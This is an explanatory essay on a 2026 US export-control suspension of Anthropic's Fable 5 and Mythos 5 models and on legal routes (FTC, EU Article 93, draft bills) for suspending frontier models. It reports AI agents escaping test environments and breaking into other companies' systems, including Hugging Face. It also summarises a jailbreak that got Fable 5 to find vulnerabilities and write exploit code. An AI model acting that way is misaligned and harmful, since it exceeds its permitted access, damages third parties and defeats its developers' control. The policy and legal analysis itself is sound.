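Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company put Fable 5 on general sale with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous.

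| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury secretary that Amazon researchers have got round Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign person's access, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets more than 100 US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
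| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstructed the events of 12 June in *The week that changed AI*. The administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the weakness or withdraw the models. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

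The department used an "is-informed letter", in which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation, whereas the government normally publishes rules listing the goods, software and technology that need a licence to be sent abroad. BIS had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

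Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, cited two provisions. One lets BIS require a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

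US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The licence requirement therefore covered a German student in Boston as well as a bank in Frankfurt. Anthropic could in principle have applied for a licence and kept serving Americans, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. A company that had verified its users' nationality beforehand might have kept its American customers online.

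The letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that this could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The department exempted those employees on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5.

### The security case

Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the result enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick wrote in his letter of the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Lutnick did not mention the jailbreak in the letter.

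The government had just seen one safeguard fail and could reasonably worry about another failure. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards keep Fable 5's users from the same abilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company also said that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

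Officials had also begun to distrust how Anthropic chose its partners. They had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

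Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested whether eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could produce the exploit demonstration, and all eight could. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat Anthropic's test on models that were already on sale. The government does not appear to have published a test that contradicts Anthropic's result.

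If the government was concerned about the reported technique, it is hard to see why it acted against Fable 5 but not against weaker models with the same ability. The case for suspending Fable 5 is stronger if officials feared the capabilities that its safeguards restricted. But in that case, blocking one technique could not have removed the danger, and officials would have needed continuing assurance that the safeguards worked.

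### Disputed notice and missing reasons

Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and the government had given it only verbal evidence. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release. Sacks gave a different account, according to Tom's Hardware. He said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused, and the administration had then acted "reluctantly".

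These accounts are partly compatible, because the government seems to have asked first, but only hours before it imposed the controls. Anthropic needed much longer to train and test a new safeguard, so withdrawing the model was probably the only quick way to satisfy the government on 12 June.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had also been no interagency review of the decision and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. Kessler denied that the decision was "based on a phone call" and said the government had assessed the risks itself.

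When lawmakers asked who had made that assessment, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both Fable 5's original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had led to the shutdown, though they could still have thought that a model this capable needed stronger ones.

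### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. When it blocks a request, Fable 5's users get an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so customers got back a slightly less useful product.

Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Lutnick gave three commitments by Anthropic as his reasons for lifting the controls: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. In its own, more detailed announcement, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing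 power for joint research.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that his letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The precise terms of the commitments are not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company is keeping them.

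### Is using a model an export?

The main legal objection is that no controlled item had left the country. When a person in Paris uses Fable 5, they send a question and receive an answer, but the model's parameters stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Mayer Brown notes that BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it.

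Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a comparison with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. Giving a foreigner in the United States source code can be a deemed export, but giving them object code is not, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a model's answers should not count as the model just because someone could use them to imitate it.

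The government could reply that imitation is now so effective that access to a model amounts to a transfer of the technology. A rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of using. The government could also argue that some answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to carry out cyberattacks. Rozenshtein takes this second argument seriously, but it only justifies blocking the dangerous answers. To justify suspending the models, the government would still have to show that the safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

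Another objection is that Lutnick's letter was too broad. He relied on a rule about military intelligence in named countries, but applied the licence requirement to every foreign person, including citizens of US allies. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members also asked whether the department had followed the notice and interagency procedures in the statute on emerging technologies.

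Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The authority to control the model's parameters seems much firmer than the authority to control everyone's use of the model. No court appears to have ruled on the question. The customer's lawsuit could have settled it, but the department lifted the controls a week after the filing, which may have made the case moot.

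### The charge that the action was political

Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the administration because it had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation it had never given to a US business. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter, saying it showed that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. The newsletter Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that it was hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush a disliked company.

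Some evidence, however, suggests that the government had a legitimate reason to act against Anthropic. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little reason to exaggerate a flaw in Anthropic's product. On 26 June OpenAI, which had much better relations with the White House, limited its new GPT-5.6 model to selected partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) harshly criticises the administration but concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

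Security worries and hostility could both have influenced the decision, and the public evidence cannot show how much each mattered. A published standard would have made the charge of favouritism easier to test, because outsiders could have checked whether other companies' models also failed to meet it.

### What the shutdown cost

There is much less evidence about the harm from this suspension than about the harm from Italy's suspension of ChatGPT. The economists who studied Italy compared it with countries that still had the service, but in June 2026 every country lost both models at once. Researchers could still compare companies that had adopted Fable 5 with similar companies that had not, but nobody appears to have published such a study.

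The most detailed figures on switching come from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many developers. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) calculated each developer's share of the text that users sent through OpenRouter. The table shows the shares for selected developers.

| Developer | 2–8 June, before release | 9–15 June, release and shutdown | 23–29 June, during shutdown |
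|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% |

The figures do not establish the analysis's conclusion that Z.ai, a Chinese company, took most of the share that Anthropic lost. Z.ai released a cheap new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June, and would probably have gained users anyway. MiniMax lost more share than Anthropic over the same two weeks, although nobody had suspended its models. Anthropic's traffic fell from about 5.95 trillion tokens in the week of the release and shutdown to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June, while the overall market grew. But that was still well above the roughly 4.6 trillion in the week before Fable 5 came out. The zeros for Z.ai are also doubtful, because the same analysis gives daily figures for an older GLM model that imply a share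 of 1 or 2 per cent.

Hammond (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the restriction, but then recovered. Annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Companies were still spending little on Fable 5 in August. Analysts and investors blamed this mainly on its high price and on older models being good enough for most work.

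The suspension gave investors more reason to worry about another shutdown than about 18 days of lost sales. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its forecast of Anthropic's 2027 revenue unchanged after the order, but lowered its estimate of the chance that the company would go public by late May 2027 from about 88 to 78 per cent. Most of that risk disappeared when the controls ended, and Anthropic priced its share offering in November 2026.

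The evidence about individual customers is mostly anecdotal. Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company whose developers include Canadians working in Canada, told a court that the shutdown had done it "existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). That claim seems exaggerated, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. A shutdown after a year of use would be far more disruptive. Spencer Fane warns that many contracts would not deal well with an 18-day shutdown, which is longer than an ordinary outage but may be too short to justify ending the contract.

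The order also interrupted safety work. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing the models when it lost access, and Trump refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. Although the order was meant to reduce the danger of cyberattacks, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that cyber defenders in other allied countries lost access too.

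### How far it is a precedent

A frontier model went offline less than five hours after a government letter arrived. The letter's threat of criminal and civil penalties was enough to make Anthropic comply, and because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled, inspectors did not have to enter a data centre. The same method would not work on an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, because its maker cannot withdraw copies that others have downloaded. Lawfare accepts that controls on a model like Mythos could be justified, but warns that restrictions may push users towards Chinese open-weight models.

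The episode is a much weaker precedent for a time-limited ban because the June letter had no end date. It resembled a suspension that lasts until a problem is fixed, but Lutnick did not state what would end it. Sacks said publicly that the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, yet talks reached an impasse within days, and on 18 June the four House members were still asking what the criteria were. Unlike OpenAI, which had known exactly what it had to do to return to Italy, Anthropic had to negotiate the terms while its models were offline.

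The letter was also not a penalty for misbehaviour. The department did not find that Anthropic had broken any law, and no one has publicly linked the jailbreak to a real attack. The shutdown may still have made other companies more cautious. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary testing scheme that Trump had set up by executive order on 2 June. OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still restricted, although it might have done so anyway. This kind of deterrent discourages companies from refusing the government's requests, so it makes them behave more safely only if the requests are good. *The Fable Fiasco*, published by the think tank R Street Institute, argues that the directive was the compulsory approval system that the executive order had expressly ruled out.

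The order also covered whole models, although the stated worry was hacking and espionage. As with the blocks on Grok, people with harmless uses lost access too. The eventual fix, a new classifier, was much narrower. It blocks the reported technique and leaves most other uses alone. The department could have first limited only cybersecurity requests and left the rest of Fable 5 running while Anthropic worked on the classifier. But officials would then have had to rely on Anthropic's filters just after learning that Amazon's researchers had got past them.

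## Which laws could suspend a frontier model?

The US government used export controls to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but lawyers still disagree about whether those controls cover access to a model. Other laws might provide a clearer legal basis. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, the EU has a law on general-purpose models, and American companies and politicians proposed several new powers in the autumn of 2026. The FTC could negotiate a ban with a fixed end date, as it did with Rite Aid, but none of the new proposals appears to include such a ban as a penalty.

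### What the FTC can forbid

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A company deceives consumers if it misleads them about something that matters to their choices, for example by advertising safeguards it does not have. Unfairness, the charge against Rite Aid, depends on injury to consumers and does not require a false claim.

Charges of unfair or deceptive practices are better suited to a chatbot that harms its users than to an agent that escapes. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the direct victim was another company. The FTC would have to show either that consumers were likely to be harmed too, perhaps because the agents had reached their data, or that OpenAI had misled the public about its security.

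Once the FTC has established a violation, it can forbid more than the violation itself, a practice lawyers call "fencing-in". The Supreme Court held in *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946) that courts should leave the agency's remedy alone unless it has "no reasonable relation to the unlawful practices found to exist". Judges usually consider how serious and deliberate the violation was, whether the company had broken the law before, and how easily it could repeat the misconduct with other products.

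If a developer falsely advertised that doctors had checked its chatbot's medical advice, the FTC could probably forbid unsupported safety claims about any of the developer's products. A two-year ban on giving medical advice would be harder to defend, because the developer could withdraw the claim and keep the feature. If the FTC instead proved that the advice was injuring people, the ban would be closely related to the violation. Suspending the whole model, including its use for translation and programming, would still be hard to justify.

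An order must also be precise enough for a judge to enforce. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that required a medical testing company to run a reasonable data security programme, because the order did not tell the company which specific acts to stop. A ban on matching shoppers' faces would be specific enough, but a ban on "dangerous cyber capabilities" might be too vague to enforce.

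### Bans that a company opposes

Rite Aid and Rytr both agreed to their bans, and a company can agree to more than a court could have ordered without its consent. In *Local Number 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), an employment discrimination case, the Supreme Court accepted this for court-approved settlements.

If a company refuses to settle, the FTC can hold its own administrative trial. The commissioners then decide the case, and the company can ask a federal appeals court to review their decision. Alternatively, the FTC can sue in federal district court for a permanent injunction. Either way, the agency has to prove a violation and defend the scope of the ban, which can take years.

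No court appears to have reviewed a contested fixed-term ban on an AI capability. Rite Aid had little to lose by accepting a five-year ban, so that length is weak evidence of what a judge would impose on a frontier developer that fought the case.

### Free speech objections

A developer could also argue that an order restricting what its model tells people violates the First Amendment. Keith Fentonmiller makes a related argument in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), which criticises a policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026. According to the statement, developers probably commit false advertising if they steer a model's answers towards objectives that users do not expect. Fentonmiller regards such steering as editing, and he cites Supreme Court decisions that gave video games full First Amendment protection and treated a platform's choices about what to show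 as protected editorial discretion.

The argument would be stronger against a ban on discussing a subject, because US courts are especially suspicious of orders that forbid speech in advance. It is weaker against a ban on what an agent does, because an agent that breaks into a server isn't expressing an opinion. Finding software flaws falls in between, because it may produce a written explanation, working attack code or both.

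Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat a companion chatbot's output as speech. The Illinois judge in the Clearview case accepted restrictions on face scans because they went no further than was needed to protect privacy. A narrow ban tied to a proven injury would have the best chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. The First Amendment does not protect false advertising.

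### How a new Commission undid the Rytr ban

Even a ban that a company accepts may not last. Rytr sells a generative AI writing service that had a function for drafting customer reviews. The FTC published its complaint against Rytr on 25 September 2024 and approved the final order on 16 December, over the dissents of commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak. The order banned Rytr from offering any service dedicated to, or promoted as, generating reviews or testimonials.

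President Trump took office the next month and made Ferguson chairman. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that told the FTC to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC set aside the Rytr order on 22 December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025), ending the ban after a year and six days. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls the decision the agency's first action under that part of the plan.

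The original complaint had accused Rytr of giving customers the means to deceive people. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the new Commission replied that the tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit, and that the complaint did not allege Rytr knew of any deception. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false one. The Commission also said the complaint had called the service unfair without adequately showing a likely injury or weighing the benefits. Ferguson had written in his dissent that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and printers.

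These criticisms of the complaint are reasonable, but the earlier majority had approved the order on the same facts and under the same statute. Only the Commission's membership and what the White House wanted had changed. Section 5(b) of the Act lets the commissioners alter or cancel an order if the facts or the law have changed, or if they believe the public interest requires it. They normally have to give the company notice and 30 days to answer, but Rytr waived that right. Companies will rarely object to having their own bans lifted, and consumers cannot block the decision.

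A five-year ban lasts longer than a presidential term, so the banned company can hope that the next administration will lift it, which weakens the deterrent. The firm in the earlier example would lose $79 million under a five-year ban. If it saw an even chance that a new Commission would lift the ban after two years, its expected loss would fall to about $57 million. A later Commission could also use Section 5(b) to tighten an order, though the company would probably fight the change.

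In its Rytr decision, the present Commission rejected the idea that a supplier breaks the law merely because somebody might misuse a tool with honest uses, and almost every frontier model has honest uses. It also promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. If the Commission brought a case against a frontier developer, a charge that the developer lied about its safeguards would fit this policy better than a charge that its model was too capable.

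### The FTC's inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC has begun to ask about such claims. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas and help it gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. If the companies' marketing overstated their safeguards, the FTC might have a deception case.

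On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

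Anthropic had also warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the demand for testimony appeared to confirm this. This is thin evidence, because OpenAI had received the same kind of subpoena. But Ferguson's position raises a question about independence, because he leads the agency while co-chairing the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up to deal with AI.

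The demands require the companies to produce evidence but do not restrict any model. No complaint, settlement or ban appears to have followed by early December 2026.

### What the EU can do under Article 93

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act expressly allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to ask a provider to restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". If the provider ignores the request, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

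The Act's duties for providers of these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026. The Commission would normally reach a withdrawal in four steps:

1. It asks the provider for documents and information.
2. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk (a large-scale danger from the most capable models), it evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts. A panel of scientists can prompt this by sending a formal alert.
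3. Its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.
4. It requests a change, a restriction or a withdrawal.

The Act does not make the dialogue compulsory. Before the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk, its evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but Article 93 does not repeat those words for withdrawal, the most severe measure. EU law generally requires authorities to choose proportionate measures, though, so the Commission would still have to explain why a smaller change was not enough. A provider could challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

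Article 93 sets no minimum or maximum length for a restriction. The Commission could ask a provider to keep a model off the market until a certain date, or until it had fixed a fault. But the punishment under the Act is a fine, so if a provider fixed the fault in a month, the Commission would struggle to justify keeping the model off the market for another year to punish the provider.

### The argument over research

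Article 93 may not cover the incidents that worry European officials most. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models, after agents from both companies escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argued that the exemption applied to those tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

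The Commission could point out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the agents damaged other companies' systems. The Act also requires providers to notify the Commission once they know a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before release, so some duties begin during development. The companies could answer that a real-world test is one that somebody plans to run outside the laboratory, whereas these agents left a closed environment by accident. The exemption would be much harder to invoke if an escaped agent ran on a model that was already on sale.

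Even if the Commission won that argument, withdrawal would be an odd remedy for a model not yet on sale in Europe. The Commission could restrict a later release or fine the provider for poor security, but Article 93 has no provision for stopping a test in a Californian data centre.

On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. An investigation alone would not suspend any model.

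### Anthropic's draft bill

Several proposals in the United States would give officials or judges a more direct power. Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026, is the most specific. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the model could cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure about 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

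Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models. An evaluator who found such a risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department would then present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other federal department or agency could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

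That last clause would probably have ruled out the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026, because the department would have had to persuade a judge first. Read literally, it might also prevent the FTC from banning a frontier model that had injured consumers. Anthropic plainly gains from such a clause, though that doesn't make it a bad idea. Congress would have to decide whether to exempt consumer protection.

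TechSpot mocks the threshold because a model that could cause 49 deaths and $999 million in damage would fall below it. Any numerical threshold has that flaw, and this one resembles the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, a 2025 California law on frontier models. A more serious problem is that the judge would have to predict harm. Nobody can measure whether an unreleased model could help to kill 60 people or only 40, so the exact figures make the test look more precise than it is.

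The bill follows *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework that Anthropic published in June. The framework covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations whose developers earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research and development. It proposes civil penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue that rise with repeated violations. Here too, the punishment is financial, and the purpose of blocking a model is to prevent harm.

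### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation built on five principles, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Under the proposal, as quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the government could stop a model's public release, or its training and internal use, if the model presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". A "well-defined administrative process" would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

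This gives officials more discretion than Anthropic's draft bill, which relies on numbers and a judge. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgments, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature. He would still rather the government make those judgments than the companies.

Amodei also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its future models. An agency could lengthen it substantially. The waiting period is the closest thing in the proposals to a time-limited ban, since it forbids one use of a model for a set number of days. But it would apply to every frontier company, including those that had done nothing wrong.

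Lifland estimates that such a wait, from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He describes both figures as highly uncertain. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait voluntarily. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In Lifland's model, this six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. For an authority designing a ban, forbidding a use can therefore matter more than postponing a model.

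Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. He would also keep existing liability for harm, so a company could not escape a lawsuit merely by complying with the new rules (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

### California, Congress and the Sanders–Casar bill

California may act before Congress. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws, and on 18 November he released its recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under these, the state would set safety standards, require independent testing and be able to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

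The recommendations are not law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A state shutdown order could have a wide reach because California has 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to the state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Companies might challenge an order that cut off customers in other states, and Congress could override the state's law.

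US Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, fine violators, and allow the government to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that neither this phrase nor California's "emergency" specifies what evidence would justify a shutdown.

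The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would impose a ban on everyone from the start, rather than as a penalty for misbehaviour. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) reports that the Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to TechSpot, developers who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison.

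The Sanders–Casar approach depends heavily on definitions. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Lorica admits being cautious about new regulation, but supporters would have to answer the same question before a prosecutor could use the ban.

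| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Potential for $1 billion in damage or about 50 deaths or serious injuries | A federal judge | No fixed term reported | The judge rules before any block, and the losing side could normally appeal |
| Amodei's blocking power | An unacceptable risk to the public | The government | No fixed term | A defined administrative process |
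| Amodei's waiting period | A significantly more capable model | The law, with an agency able to extend the wait | 60 to 90 days at first | Not specified |
| California's shutdown power | An emergency | The state | No term announced | None announced |
| SAFE AI Act outline | A serious and immediate danger | The federal government | No term announced | None announced |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence or precursor traits | Congress, through the ban itself | No end date reported for the ban | A criminal trial for alleged breaches |

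None of these proposals appears to contain a fixed-term ban as a penalty. They aim to stop dangerous models, so most of their triggers concern what a model might do, not what its developer did wrong. A company could therefore lose a model despite an excellent record, or keep one despite being careless if the model was too weak to be dangerous. Congress could add a ban for repeated violations to any of these proposals, alongside the fines.

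### Suspending government purchases

A government can also suspend its own use of a model without proving that the company broke the law. J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen argued for this in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, after Grok produced sexualised images of women and children. Branch says that White House guidance already tells agencies to suspend AI systems when new evidence reveals risks they cannot adequately reduce, and that agencies should therefore have stopped using Grok until its maker could show that it was safe and under control. Branch stresses that such a suspension "is not punitive".

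The proposal would have left the public free to use Grok, so it would not have protected the people in the pictures. But it would have put commercial pressure on xAI without disrupting other customers the way the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia did. Branch also points out that the US government is the world's largest technology buyer and that its choices give a product legitimacy.

Branch argues that it is fair to single out Grok even if every large model has flaws, because faults elsewhere do not excuse a system that crosses a clear line. This argument is persuasive for sexual images of children, which are illegal almost everywhere. It is less helpful for ordinary failures, because an agency would have to compare models to know whether a replacement was any safer.

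Government buying decisions can be political too, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests. A federal district court blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Companies can therefore get a judge to review their exclusion from government business, though they may lose contracts while they wait.

Procurement law also has the closest thing to a fixed-term penalty. US agencies can debar a contractor from federal business for misconduct, generally for up to three years, although the stated purpose in federal rules is to protect the government, not to punish. In March 2026, California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) gave officials 120 days to recommend reforms to the state's powers to suspend contractors or make them ineligible. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and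 Procurement Framework* (2026) explains that the reforms would target companies that a court had found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Unlike the emergency powers, such an exclusion would depend on proven misconduct.

### Should officials be able to act before a judge rules?

Emergency powers are attractive because an AI agent can do a lot of damage within hours. The Commerce Department's letter took two models offline in less than five hours. Under Anthropic's draft bill, an evaluator could take three days to report a completed assessment, and government lawyers would then have to prepare a case. That would be far too slow to stop an agent that was breaking into hospitals' computers.

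US law already allows some seizures without a prior hearing. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed city inspectors to seize and destroy a few dozen barrels of poultry they considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. Wrongly suspending a frontier model would do much more harm, to its users as well as its owner. Winning a lawsuit a year later would not bring back customers who had left.

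The June suspension, which came without stated reasons or conditions, shows the danger of leaving the decision to officials alone. Officials also have an incentive to suspend too readily, because the public will blame them if they fail to prevent a disaster, while companies and customers bear the losses from an unnecessary shutdown. A minister or governor who can suspend a product without review can also use that threat to get other concessions from its maker.

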